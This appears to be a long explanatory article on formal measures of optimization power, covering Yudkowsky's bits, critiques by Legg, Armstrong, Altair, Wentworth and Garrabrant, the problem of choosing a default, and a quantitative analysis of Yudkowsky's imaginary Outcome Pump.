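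A narrow target can still have an enormous number of members. There are about 10¹⁰⁴ possible chains of 80 amino acids, and if one in 10¹¹ binds ATP, some 10⁹³ chains do. Specifying one chain exactly would take 346 bits, more than nine times the score for finding any chain that binds ATP.

The 37 bits apply only to binding ATP well enough to survive the eight rounds. Keefe and Szostak later mutated the survivors and selected again, until 34% of the mixture bound ATP. The best result, protein 18-19, bound ATP tightly and bound other molecules of the same type at least a thousand times more weakly. Proteins that good are presumably rarer than one in 10¹¹, but the experiment didn't measure their frequency in the random mixture, because they came from further mutation and selection.

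It is also unclear what should count as success. Brem notes that the early binders seem to have used their attached RNA to hold the ATP, so 10¹¹ of the proteins without it might not include even one that works. *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein*, a later study, found that protein 18-19, unlike many natural proteins, stays folded and dissolved only when there is plenty of the molecule it binds. Ranking proteins by how well they would serve a living cell would probably give a higher number of bits. Brem also reports the one in 10¹¹ as an estimate for any given biological activity, although the experiment tested only one.

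Researchers have also measured how many more bits better performance requires. Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues (2004), in *Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures*, compared eleven RNA molecules that bind GTP, a relative of ATP. They found that binding ten times as tightly required about 10 more bits, which means that molecules that bind this well are about a thousand times rarer.

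Equal improvements in performance need not add equal numbers of bits. Hazen and his colleagues generated 10 million random programs, each 300 instructions long, in Avida, a software world whose digital organisms are small programs. They ranked the programs by how many times each carried out a simple logical operation. The number of bits rose smoothly over most of the range but always jumped between 48 and 49 executions, and again between 58 and 59. They suggest that there are several unrelated ways of doing the task, each with a maximum number of executions. Just above one of these maximums, a whole class of programs no longer qualifies, so one more execution adds many bits. When they instead ranked strings of 100 random digits by the number of 1s, the curve had no jumps. The wall of switches behaves like these strings, but real problems may be more like Avida.

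### Small targets that are easy to hit

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected to the measure in a comment under *Optimization*. He wrote that a tiny target in a gigantic space can be trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure or its structure is deceptive.

A narrower target can be easier to hit. Suppose a panel has 1,000 switches with a single correct setting, and a dial shows how many are in the right position. One can solve it in at most 1,000 trials by flipping the switches one at a time and flipping back any that make the dial fall. The result measures 1,000 bits. A second panel has 20 switches and a lamp that lights only when all of them are right. Solving it takes about 524,000 trials on average, but the result measures 20 bits. On a deceptive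 panel, the dial rises with each switch turned on, but the best setting by far has them all off. A search that follows the dial will almost always end with them all on.

Phil Goetz, another reader, gave a continuous version in which the aim is to find the point closest to the centre of a space. If we start at a random point inside a ball around the centre and halve every coordinate ten times, we end up inside a ball with 1/1,024 of the original radius. This counts as at least 30 bits of optimization in three dimensions and at least 1,000 in 100 dimensions, although the method is the same few lines of code and the task is no harder.

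A reader posting as Andy the Programmer suggested translating the hard space into the terms of the easy one before comparing them. Legg answered that any problem can be made easy by listing the points in order of desirability, but whoever makes that list has already solved the problem. Another commenter observed that such a translation also amounts to choosing a different baseline.

Yudkowsky took up that idea in his reply, writing that the order in which someone searches works like a baseline, because we look first where we think the solution is most likely to be, as when we look for lost keys. An obvious solution is one with a high probability under that baseline. A burglar who opens a safe with the owner's birthday has hit a target that is tiny if all codes are equally likely, but much larger if codes are weighted by how often people choose them.

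Yudkowsky did not want to build obviousness into the definition of optimization power, because what is obvious depends on who is looking. He distinguished how difficult a problem feels, how much optimization power goes into solving it, and how much intelligence that takes. Deep Blue's programmers did a fixed amount of work and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button, while Kasparov had to exert himself in every game. Yudkowsky thinks we should compare Kasparov with Deep Blue, not with its programmers. Our bodies also optimize without any feeling of effort, since part of the brainstem constantly regulates breathing and heartbeat.

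The dispute continued in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, where a reader compared two tasks that each require writing 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. In the second, the bits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits. Yet a short program can do the first task, while the second takes real skill. Yudkowsky answered that the alternating string looks easy because we immediately see the short program that produces it. Someone who could only submit random strings and learn whether they passed would find the first task harder. He concluded that the human sense of what is impressive is more complicated than optimization power, and that we should build it out of the simpler notion.

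He also used checkers to show where he thought the objection led. Programmers had recently written a program that plays provably correct checkers from the standard starting position. If a problem stops needing optimization once a simple procedure can handle it, he wrote, then playing checkers needs none, and the program is like water running downhill. Some readers took this as his own opinion and protested that a known solution still has to come from somewhere. He then explained that he considered the program the most powerful optimizer possible for checkers from that position, and that it was "entirely irrelevant" that the program was deterministic or provably correct. This is right under the formula, because the program's results are as improbable under random play as they were before anyone had a proof.

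Yudkowsky had introduced the number of bits to measure the power of a mind, but Legg still objected that a very simple algorithm on very modest hardware could get a massive score without being a powerful mind "in any reasonable sense". Legg thought that one could deny this only by putting great faith in the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. If problems were drawn evenly from that whole collection, the size of the target would be a fair guide to how hard it is to find, but the problems people actually face have far more structure.

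Legg's objection refutes the claim that bits measure the power of a mind, as the panel with the dial shows. In a comment under *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not directly equate intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain, and that he wanted to account for the resources used. Another reader, Tim Tyler, had pointed out that exhaustive search would usually be the best method if nobody counted time, trials or cost. But the objection doesn't refute the more modest claim that bits measure how unlikely a result would otherwise have been. The person at the panel brought about a result that would otherwise have had one chance in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the number of bits is correct whether that took a genius or a simple routine.

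### When a high score is evidence of a process

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky also argued that highly optimized events are strong evidence for an optimization process, because the bits measure how surprised we should be if no such process were around. One reader objected that a 10-bit result counts against a process known to deliver at least 100 bits, and compared Yudkowsky's argument to the misuse of p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing special is going on. It doesn't take into account how probable the result would be if something special *were* going on.

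Suppose a building may or may not have a caretaker. If it has one, all ten lights are on 99% of the time, and on the other evenings she misses exactly one. If it doesn't, each light is on or off by the toss of a coin. A visitor can compare the two hypotheses:

| Lights on | Optimization power | Probability with caretaker | Probability without | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 10 bits | 99% | 0.10% | About 1,000 to 1 for a caretaker |
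| Nine | 6.5 bits | 1% | 0.98% | Almost none either way |
| Eight | 4.2 bits | 0% | 4.4% | Rules a caretaker out |

Nine lights would pass the usual test of statistical significance, since chance alone produces nine or more on only 1.1% of evenings. But an evening with nine lights is no more typical of this caretaker than of coin tosses. The comparison uses the probability of exactly nine lights, not nine or more, as the reader insisted.

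The score is rarely zero, even when nobody is in the building. If coin tosses set the wall, the average score over all 1,024 settings is 1.08 bits. We should therefore expect a score of one or two bits on a single evening without any optimization process.

The reader allowed that Yudkowsky's version works if we assume that a process, if there is one, is equally likely to produce any number of bits. Each extra bit then halves the probability of getting the result by chance but doesn't change the probability of getting it from a process, so the odds in favour of a process double. That assumption may be a reasonable starting point for alien machinery, since we know nothing about its makers, but it is a poor one for a caretaker whose habits we know.

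Yudkowsky requires that supposing an optimizer improve prediction by more bits than the supposition uses, which partly remedies the problem. The bits used include the evidence from which an observer infers the optimizer, its target and its power, and only the observations that these conclusions then predict count as a gain. In the building, a visitor could use the first week to learn how often the supposed caretaker misses a light, then check whether the same pattern holds in the second week.

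The number of attempts also matters, but the formula leaves it out. A protein that binds ATP scores 37 bits, but Keefe and Szostak began with 6 × 10¹² random proteins, so we should expect dozens of binders before any selection. Finding one in the starting mixture would be no evidence of an optimization process. After eight rounds of selection, a protein picked at random from the mixture had about a 6% chance of binding, up from one in 10¹¹. To see what the selection did, we have to apply the measure to a protein drawn at random rather than to the best one we can find.

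### Using the measure without exact values

Yudkowsky wrote in *Optimization* that nobody can measure optimization exactly outside small, formal domains. We cannot list every arrangement of a car's atoms, let alone rank them. He compared optimization power to ideal Bayesian reasoning, which nobody can carry out in full either but which practical methods are meant to approximate. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he called it a "gold standard".

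*Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* describes the practical difficulty of calculating an exact value, which requires knowing every possible configuration and how well each one performs. The fire messages are easy to list, but finding out how each one performs would take studies of many fire departments. With RNA, a laboratory can measure how well any one molecule binds, but not all 10¹⁴ different molecules in a typical experiment.

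The difference in bits between two results is often easier to find than the total for either. If one result is a thousand times rarer than another under the same baseline, it is worth about 10 bits more, whatever the size of the whole space. The GTP finding is a difference of this kind.

Random trials can also give a lower bound on the number of bits. If *n* independent draws from the baseline produce nothing as good as the result, we can be about 95% confident that the probability of doing at least as well is below 3/*n*. Ten million failures would thus put the result above 21 bits. The same method works for chess, where nobody could list all the games. If a player who chooses legal moves at random lost a million games in a row to Stockfish, we could be fairly sure that beating it is worth at least 18 bits against that baseline. We could not tell from those games whether the true figure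 is 20 bits or 200, and each additional bit doubles the number of trials needed.

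## Measures that use utilities and the default course of events

Optimization power depends only on how outcomes rank, so it does not measure how much better one outcome is than the next. If ten outcomes are equally likely under the baseline, the best scores 3.3 bits and the second best 2.3. These scores are the same whether the top two outcomes are prizes of £1,001 and £1,000 or prizes of £1,000,000 and £10.

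The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong complained in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, but not how good it is. He saw no reason to fear an AI whose solution was ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Some readers thought this was a point in the measure's favour. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99, one bit is enough to get such a solution, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01, because the problem leaves no room for more.

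The reply works for outcomes that are certain, but not for gambles. Armstrong considered eight equally likely outcomes with utilities from 0 to 7. The best scores 3 bits, the second best 2 and the fourth best 1. A coin toss between the best and the fourth best averages 2 bits, the same as getting the second best for certain. If the utility of the best outcome rises to ten trillion, the coin toss becomes far better than the certain outcome, but both still score 2 bits. If the utility of the second best then rises to ten trillion minus one, the certain outcome becomes better by about five trillion, but the scores are still equal.

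Bagiński gives a similar example in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*. One agent has an even chance of reaching the best or the third-best state. Another reaches the second best 99% of the time and the fourth best otherwise. As with the two plans for the light switches, a ranking of the states is not enough to compare the agents. Converting ranks into bits gives an answer, but the answer depends on the baseline. If the four states are equally likely under the baseline, the first agent averages 1.21 bits and the second 0.99. If the baseline probabilities are instead 40%, 5%, 50% and 5%, from best to worst, the first averages 0.70 and the second 1.14. The baseline is only a forecast of what would happen without either agent, so it should not determine which gamble is better.

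Bagiński finds the same difficulty with results spread over time. Ranks cannot be averaged, so one can only pick the best, worst or median moment, or judge the state at some chosen time. Bits can be added over time, but maximizing the sum is ordinary reward maximization, and he doubts that a notion of optimization based on orderings would then be much use. A reader answered that only the later state matters. This view works better for a rocket bringing samples home than for a heating system, because a warm evening doesn't make up for a freezing day.

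### Luck and steering

Someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in ten million scores 23.3 bits without having steered anything. The formula looks only at the outcome that happened. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore scores an action by averaging over everything it might have led to:

OP(*a*) = Σ *p*ₐ(*x*) OP(*x*)

Here *p*ₐ(*x*) is the probability of outcome *x* given action *a*, while OP(*x*) uses the default distribution *p*. If the default is holding a random ticket, a player who picks her own numbers has the same one in ten million chance of winning, so her average is about 0.000002 bits. A player who has rigged the draw and always wins averages 23.3 bits.

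The average removes luck, but as with the wall set by coin tosses, doing nothing still scores above zero. The average can also favour the wrong action. The follow-up post, *Optimisation measures* (2023), shows this with a three-outcome example. In a concrete version, a harvest will be 0, 3 or 4 tonnes, each equally likely if the farmer does nothing, and utility equals tonnes. Irrigation guarantees 3 tonnes, while a risky new seed gives 0 or 4 with equal probability. The expected harvest is 3 tonnes with irrigation, 2.33 with neither and 2 with the seed, but their average scores run in the opposite order, at 0.58, 0.72 and 0.79 bits.

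### Putting utilities into the formula

Alex Altair had already tried to use utilities in *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012). He imagined two processes that reach the same utility and leave the same fraction of outcomes above them. The second has missed much more than the first if some outcomes above it have enormous utilities, and has avoided much more if some outcomes below it are terrible. Both processes still get the same number of bits in either case.

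Altair wanted a score with the same sign as the change in expected utility. He also wanted a constant score to mean exponential growth, because he thought optimization processes naturally improve their own ability to improve. The rate of change of expected utility, E, meets the first requirement but not the second. Dividing by E fixes that but gives the wrong sign when E is negative, so he tentatively divided by its absolute value:

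OP = (dE/d*t*) / |E|

If expected utility is 100 and rising by 5 a year, the score is 0.05 a year. If the score stayed at that level, expected utility would double in about 14 years. A commenter preferred the plain rate of change, arguing that exponential growth in utility ought to require growing optimization power.

*Optimisation measures* adapts the formula to a single action by dividing the change in expected utility by the absolute value of the default expected utility. Irrigation then scores 0.67/2.33, or 0.29, and the seed scores −0.14. The order is now right, but adding 100 to every utility cuts irrigation's score to 0.0065, even though it changes no choice. Altair recognized that his formula needs a true zero and suggested placing it where a process has no resources, since it can then do nothing. Having no resources is a natural zero for power, but utility may depend on much else.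 For example, a parent might prefer destitution to a world where she is rich but her children suffer.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries another route. Instead of asking what fraction of the default probability lies on outcomes at least as good as *x*, it asks what fraction of the default expected utility comes from them, counting utility from the worst outcome, *w*, upwards:

OP(*x*) = −log₂ [ Σ *p*(*y*)(*u*(*y*) − *u*(*w*)) over *y* at least as good as *x* / Σ *p*(*y*)(*u*(*y*) − *u*(*w*)) over all *y* ]

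Rescaling the utilities or adding a constant to them does not change this score. For the harvest, 4 tonnes accounts for four sevenths of the total and scores 0.81 bits. A harvest of 3 tonnes scores zero, because the only worse outcome contributes nothing to the total. Irrigation therefore scores 0 bits and the seed 0.40.

The post rejects this measure for another reason, claiming that adding an outcome with zero probability and a hugely negative utility could push the score arbitrarily low. In fact, such an outcome raises the score. If we add an impossible harvest of minus 1,000 tonnes, the real outcomes become almost equal in value when measured from the new worst one. The score for 4 tonnes then rises to 1.58 bits and the score for 3 tonnes to 0.58, nearly what the ranking alone gave, so the formula loses the information about utilities that it was supposed to add.

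### Utility as description length

In 2021 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, connected utility with information in a different way. Take any utility function over a finite set of outcomes and build a probability model from it:

*q*(*x*) = 2^*u*(*x*) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^*u*(*y*)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. In an ideal code based on this model, the description of outcome *x* has a length of

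log₂ (1/*q*(*x*)) = log₂ Z − *u*(*x*)

so each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit. Averaging over the outcomes of an action gives

expected length = log₂ Z − expected utility

Z doesn't depend on the action. The action with the highest expected utility is therefore always the one with the shortest expected description.

For harvests of 0, 3 and 4 tonnes, the weights are 1, 8 and 16, and Z is 25. The descriptions are 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits long. Irrigation has an expected length of 1.64 bits and the seed 2.64. This one-bit difference corresponds to the one-tonne difference between their expected harvests.

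Anyone who maximizes expected utility can thus be described as making the world easy to encode under a particular model. The model is not a forecast and is unrelated to what would happen by default. The maximizer also doesn't try to match the model's probabilities, because that would give an expected code length of 1.12 bits, whereas getting 4 tonnes every time gives 0.64 bits.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also points out that these bits are not a universal unit. Doubling all the utilities leaves every choice the same but widens the gap between irrigation and the seed from one bit to two. Wentworth's result translates exactly between two ways of stating the same preference, but since utility has no fixed scale, the bits don't have one either.

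### Seven conditions

Shannon had derived entropy from a few requirements that any measure of information should meet. The 2023 posts hoped to do the same for optimization. *Optimisation measures* lists seven requirements for a score that depends on the default distribution, the action's distribution and the utility function:

1. **Continuity.** A small change in the probabilities or utilities changes the score only slightly.
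2. **Scaling.** Multiplying every utility by the same positive number changes nothing.
3. **Translation.** Adding the same number to every utility changes nothing.
4. **Zero.** An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
5. **Monotonicity.** An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. **Convex-linearity.** Choosing at random between two actions scores the corresponding average of their scores.
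7. **Interesting and not weird.** The score reveals something that expected utility doesn't, and irrelevant outcomes don't upset it.

Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over outcomes, satisfies scaling, translation and convex-linearity. It fails zero and monotonicity, as in the harvest example, and it also fails continuity. If the utility of 3 tonnes rises gradually towards that of 4 tonnes, the score for 4 tonnes stays at 1.58 bits until the two utilities are equal, then drops suddenly to 0.58 bits.

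The post proves that the first six requirements leave almost no freedom. Convex-linearity means that an action's score is an average of scores attached to single outcomes. Monotonicity means that these averages rank all actions as expected utility does. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the scores of single outcomes must then be the original utilities, apart from a change of unit and zero point. The zero requirement fixes the zero point, leaving

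score = (expected utility with the action − default expected utility) / unit

The unit may depend on the default and the utility function, but not on the action. If the unit is the gap between the best and worst harvests, irrigation scores 0.17 and the seed −0.08. This measure is just expected utility, so it fails the requirement of being interesting.

That last requirement is informal, so the result is not a strict impossibility. The post calls it "moderately strong evidence", because a cleverly chosen unit might still be useful. The first six requirements, which are formal, can hold together only if we exclude complete indifference. If we shrink every utility towards zero, the scaling requirement keeps the score constant, while continuity makes it approach the score of someone indifferent between all outcomes, which must be zero. Every score would then be zero, which violates monotonicity.

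The measure must give up at least one of these properties if it is to add anything to expected utility. In the comments on the post, one author wanted to keep scaling and translation but would consider giving up zero and monotonicity if given a reason. A reader offered the example of someone who wants money and can either take a menial job or commit an armed robbery and get away with it. If the job pays more, it scores higher under monotonicity, even though the robbery is harder to pull off. The author replied that we may want to credit only useful optimization, and not a difficult feat that brings the robber neither pleasure nor much money.

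Both intuitions are reasonable, but they are about different quantities. Yudkowsky's bits measure how unlikely a result was, and a less likely result isn't necessarily worth much more. A score that has to follow expected utility measures benefit instead. Anyone who wants to know both is better off reporting two numbers.

### The least disturbance that would do as well

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up convex-linearity instead. His measure, which *Optimisation measures* presents, starts with how far an action disturbs the default distribution, whether or not the change is useful. It then takes the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as much expected utility. A farmer who irrigates and also repaints the barn disturbs the world more than one who only irrigates, but scores no higher if nobody cares about the barn. Armstrong had suggested measuring optimization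 by the size of the deviation from the status quo. An asteroid strike would score very high on that measure, but it would not on Garrabrant's unless somebody wanted the strike.

The measure of disturbance is relative entropy, D(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)), which is zero when two distributions are identical. For an action that raises expected utility, the score is

OP = the minimum of D(*p*‖*q*) over all *q* with at least the action's expected utility

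If an action lowers expected utility below the default, its score is minus the size of the smallest disturbance that would bring the action's distribution back to at least the default expected utility.

Irrigation yields 3 tonnes on average. The distribution with that average that is nearest to the default assigns probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 to yields of 0, 3 and 4 tonnes. The disturbance is 0.14 bits, which is irrigation's score. The seed scores −0.02.

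| Measure | Do nothing | Irrigate | New seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, in tonnes | 2.33 | 3 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky's bits, averaged | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Utility-weighted bits | 0.27 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Altair's ratio | 0 | 0.29 | −0.14 |
| Bits of description saved, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Garrabrant's bits | 0 | 0.14 | −0.02 |

Without convex-linearity, an action's score is no longer an average of scores for single outcomes. If the default chance of a good harvest is 50%, a method that raises it to 75% scores 0.21 bits. A farmer who tosses a coin to decide whether to use the method has a 62.5% chance and scores 0.05 bits, less than half as much. *Optimisation measures* compares this to having a notion of entropy without a notion of information.

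The post calls the measure "not obviously weird", but it has the kind of flaw that the seventh requirement was meant to exclude. If we add a harvest of a million tonnes that is impossible both by default and with irrigation, irrigation's score falls below a millionth of a bit. This happens because the hypothetical distribution *q* can raise the expected yield to 3 tonnes by putting a tiny probability on the impossible harvest, which barely changes the other probabilities. Without such an outcome, an action that guarantees the best result scores infinitely many bits, even if that result had a 99% chance by default.

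Swapping the two distributions in the relative entropy fixes both problems. Putting any probability on an impossible outcome then makes the relative entropy infinite, and guaranteeing the best result gets the same score as under Yudkowsky's formula, 0.01 bits in the 99% case. But a vast harvest would still shrink the score if it were very improbable rather than impossible.

### Choosing a default

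All these measures except Wentworth's compare the world with how it would have gone otherwise. In 2012 Altair admitted that he couldn't say what "in the absence of" an optimization process means. The matter that makes up the process might be gone, might be present but inactive, or might never have existed. He wrote that one can more or less imagine the absence of an AI in a box, but that the absence of evolution or a forest fire is harder to imagine.

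The default course of events can't simply be a forecast, because a forecast may already account for the agent's competence. A reader of *Optimisation measures* quoted the essay *Meaning and Agency*, in which a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. The baseline is supposed to have the friend turning at random, but every route sampled from Yudkowsky's actual beliefs ends at the airport, because he believes that his friend is competent. To get the baseline, he has to forget his friend's competence while remembering everything else about the city. The essay suggests that a general procedure for doing this would probably need an "agency detector", in which case the measure could only check agents that were already suspected.

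*Robust Constraint*, an unfinished web page proposing a new foundation for the concept, describes the choice as a dilemma. If the system includes the agent, the forecast already contains all the agent's effects, and if it doesn't, we have to intervene on the model and set the agent's behaviour ourselves. Armstrong noticed a related difficulty in comparing outcomes. A complete description of a final state includes whether the process exists, so no outcome with the process is strictly the same as one without it. We have to leave the process out of the description to compare them.

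A commenter on Altair's 2012 post suggested using random noise in place of an agent's output as the default for comparison. For an AI connected to the world by a cable, every possible signal would be equally likely. The AI's score would be its expected utility minus the average over all signals, and a second commenter proposed dividing by the standard deviation. Altair objected that forest fires and car factories have no clear list of outputs, and that random output can be far more destructive than none. For example, a car with random controls hits things, but it would stay still without a driver. Suppose nine of ten control settings cause a crash worth −10 and the tenth keeps the car parked, worth 0. The average is −9 and the standard deviation is 3, so staying parked scores three standard deviations, whereas it would score zero if the default were inaction.

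Bagiński sets the default by naming a reference agent, which may do nothing, and measuring other agents against it. This makes the choice of default explicit but doesn't show that it is the right one. When someone can physically remove the process, they can find the default by experiment. In a discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one participant described a robot that tidies a room. The room would have only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, so tidying it counts as 11 bits of optimization. One could set up the same mess twice and record what happens with and without the robot.

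Nobody can rerun the history of life without natural selection, but one can specify which part of the process to leave out. The commenter who proposed random noise also suggested listing the mutations that occurred in a population and comparing the set that became permanent with random subsets of the list. With ten mutations, three helpful and seven harmful, there are 1,024 subsets. If the population kept exactly the three helpful ones, no other subset is as good, so the score is 10 bits. This default keeps the organisms and their mutations and removes only selection. A default with no living things would give a much larger number, but it would measure the effect of life rather than of selection.

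*Robust Constraint* avoids defaults by working with possibilities instead of probabilities. A set of constraints is robust for a given time if every state they allow will still be good enough after that time. Suppose a heater and closed windows bring a greenhouse to between 18 and 22 degrees, and the temperature can drift by at most one degree an hour. After three hours it will be between 15 and 25. If that whole range suits the tomatoes, the constraints are robust for three hours, and nobody had to estimate what an unheated greenhouse would do. But the test gives the same result on a summer day when the greenhouse would have stayed in that range with the heater off.

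## The Outcome Pump, a steering device without a mind

The Outcome Pump is an imaginary device that Yudkowsky described in the 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. It contains a tiny time machine connected to sensors, and it resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The default course of events is simply whatever would happen if nobody switched the device on. If the user specifies heads and tosses a coin, she will see heads. She never experiences a reset, because in the story any future that contains one is inconsistent and so never happens. The device can't break the laws of physics. If someone requests something too unlikely, the time machine breaks down before the outcome occurs.

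In the essay's main example, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his mother is trapped inside. The pump doesn't understand English, so he holds up a photograph to identify her and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button that makes a reset nearly certain in any future where the user presses it, but a burning beam crushes him before he can press it. If he had ruled out explosions, his mother might have fallen from a window and broken her neck.

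Yudkowsky argues that the user wanted much more than he asked for. He wanted his mother alive, unhurt and not traumatized, and he would have accepted the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of another person. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes all of human morality. In May 2024, he added a note objecting to readers who took the story as a claim that a superintelligent AI would fail to understand what people want. He wrote that his subject was how much information it takes to specify human values, and that the example isn't about an AI.

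### What resetting does to the probabilities

Suppose that each run of events ends in outcome *x* with baseline probability *p*(*x*), independently of the other runs. The pump keeps a run if it ends in the target T, which has a total probability of *p*(T), and resets it otherwise. The chance that the first run it keeps ends in a particular outcome *x* in T is

*p*(*x*) + (1 − *p*(T)) *p*(*x*) + (1 − *p*(T))² *p*(*x*) + … = *p*(*x*) / *p*(T)

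This is the baseline conditioned on T. The pump has therefore exerted log₂(1/*p*(T)) bits of optimization, which is one bit for the coin.

Conditioning is also the smallest change to the baseline that makes the target certain, if we measure the change by relative entropy with the new distribution first. (In the other order it would be infinite, because the new distribution rules out outcomes that the baseline allows.) Let *q* be any distribution with all its probability on T, and let *r* be the baseline conditioned on T, so that *p*(*x*) = *p*(T) *r*(*x*) inside T. Substituting this into the definition gives

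D(*q*‖*p*) = Σ *q*(*x*) log₂(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)) = log₂(1/*p*(T)) + D(*q*‖*r*)

The first term is the same for every *q*. The second is never negative, because the natural logarithm of a positive number *t* is at most *t* − 1, with equality only at *t* = 1. Summing over the outcomes that *q* allows,

−D(*q*‖*r*) = Σ *q*(*x*) log₂(*r*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) ≤ (1/ln 2) Σ (*r*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)) ≤ 0

Equality holds only if *q* and *r* are identical. Conditioning therefore requires exactly log₂(1/*p*(T)) bits, and every other way of guaranteeing the target requires more. If the target is an even number on a fair die, conditioning gives two, four and six a chance of one third each and requires 1 bit. A device that always produced a six would also hit the target, but it would require 2.58 bits.

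The user can also set a different reset probability for each outcome. If the pump keeps a run ending in *x* with probability *k*(*x*), the final probabilities are proportional to *p*(*x*) *k*(*x*). In the essay's example, the reset probability is 99% for heads and 1% for tails, so a fair coin lands tails 99 times in 100.

### How breakdowns limit the power

Yudkowsky gives no formula for the mechanical failure, but a simple model shows what it implies. Suppose that each run hits the target with probability *p*, ends in a breakdown with probability *f*, and otherwise leads to a reset. Adding up the runs as before gives

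P(target) = *p* / (*p* + *f*)

If the chance of a breakdown is one in a billion per run, the pump hits a 20-bit target 99.9% of the time, a 30-bit target 48% of the time and a 40-bit target about once in 1,100 attempts. To succeed with probability *s*, it can exert at most

log₂(1/*f*) − log₂(*s*/(1 − *s*)) bits

For this machine, the limit is 29.9 bits for an even chance of success and 23.3 bits for a 99% chance. If the machine broke down a thousand times less often, its limit would be only about 10 bits higher.

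Faulty sensors are worse, because the user may not notice the failure. One reader of the essay pointed out that the pump becomes unreliable once the requested event is about as unlikely as a false reading. The same formula applies, with the chance of a false reading in place of *f*. If the sensors wrongly register the target once in a billion runs, someone who asks for a 40-bit event will get a false reading 99.9% of the time.

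### The fire in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that, without the pump, the mother has a 3% chance of ending up outside and dead (2% from an explosion and 1% from a fall), a 1% chance of being carried out alive by firefighters, and a 0.5% chance of walking out. Otherwise she stays inside. Suppose also that the user presses the Regret Button after 95% of the deaths outside, is too badly hurt to press it after the other 5%, and never presses it if the mother is rescued.

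| Request | Baseline chance | Bits | Dead | Carried out | Walks out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of the building | 4.5% | 4.5 | 67% | 22% | 11% |
| Out, with no explosion | 2.5% | 5.3 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Out, with the button never pressed | 1.65% | 5.9 | 9% | 61% | 30% |
| Out and alive | 1.5% | 6.1 | 0% | 67% | 33% |

A wish only for the user's mother to be "out of the building" leaves her dead two times in three, as Yudkowsky feared. But requiring her to be alive takes only 1.6 more bits and makes rescue by firefighters the most likely result. The regret button also helps a great deal, although whenever she still dies, the user is too badly hurt to press it.

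Several readers made this kind of objection. One argued that resetting brings about probable events more often than improbable ones, and that firefighters are much more probable than a nuclear bomb or the arrival of aliens. A few conditions, such as the mother being uninjured and moving slowly, would therefore soon make a proper rescue the most likely outcome. Another denied that the pump is equivalent to a malicious genie, because such a genie would look for the worst outcome that fits the wording, perhaps one where the mother survives with terrible burns, whereas the pump only samples from the outcomes that fit.

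The mathematics partly supports them. Conditioning on T can't multiply the probability of any event by more than 1/*p*(T). For "out and alive" the limit is a factor of 67, so a nuclear explosion with a baseline chance of one in a trillion would still have a chance of at most one in 15 billion. The user can therefore ignore extremely rare harms, though he still has to exclude the common ones.

This protection weakens as the requested outcome becomes less likely. Suppose the mother can't walk and the nearest fire station is an hour away. Ordinary rescues might then have a combined chance of one in a billion, and an explosion that throws her alive into a lake a chance of one in a hundred million. A pump set to "out and alive" would produce the explosion ten times as often as a rescue. A reader recalled a similar device in Isaac Asimov's stories about thiotimoline, a chemical that had to end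 up wet. Normally somebody would pour water on it, but if its owner locked it in a strong safe, a hurricane might come instead.

Another reader proposed letting the user judge the outcome. The pump would reset time unless the user entered a long password, which he would do only if he was satisfied. The reader admitted that the pump might rewire the user's brain so that he hated his mother, but thought a proper rescue far more likely. This is the faulty-sensor problem again, with mistaken satisfaction as the false reading, but the reader is probably right when a good rescue has a 1.5% chance. Yudkowsky's claim that a safe wish must include all of human morality therefore seems too strong for easy requests. It is more convincing for requests so improbable that deception or brain damage is more likely than a real success to produce the password.

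These calculations all assume a known baseline, but readers disagreed about what it is. The 1% for firefighters is a forecast by someone who doesn't know whether a fire engine is already on its way. If each reset restores the world exactly, the engine is on its way in every run or in none, and runs can differ only through quantum chance. If no engine is coming, "out of the building" leaves the person dead 86% of the time instead of 67%.

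One reader guessed that the most likely result would be whichever one required the least movement of particles, which he thought would usually be something like an explosion. Another thought that corrupting the sensors or nudging the firefighters' decisions would require less movement. Neither could say how much quantum chance can change within five minutes. A third reader observed that the aliens in Yudkowsky's essay would have had to set out long before anyone switched the pump on, so resetting the last few minutes could not bring them. He concluded that the pump works by magic and samples from the forecast that the user ought to make. The formulas hold for any of these baselines, but the reassuring numbers in the table depend on a baseline in which ordinary rescues are reasonably common.

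### Conditioning and maximizing

A maximizer picks the best outcome it can reach, however rare that outcome is under the baseline. A pump with a fixed target leaves the relative odds of the outcomes inside the target unchanged. A pump with graded reset probabilities falls between the two. In the harvest example, a maximizer gets 4 tonnes every time. If the chance of keeping a run doubles with each extra tonne, the pump produces 0, 3 and 4 tonnes with probabilities of 4%, 32% and 64%, the same as in Wentworth's model.

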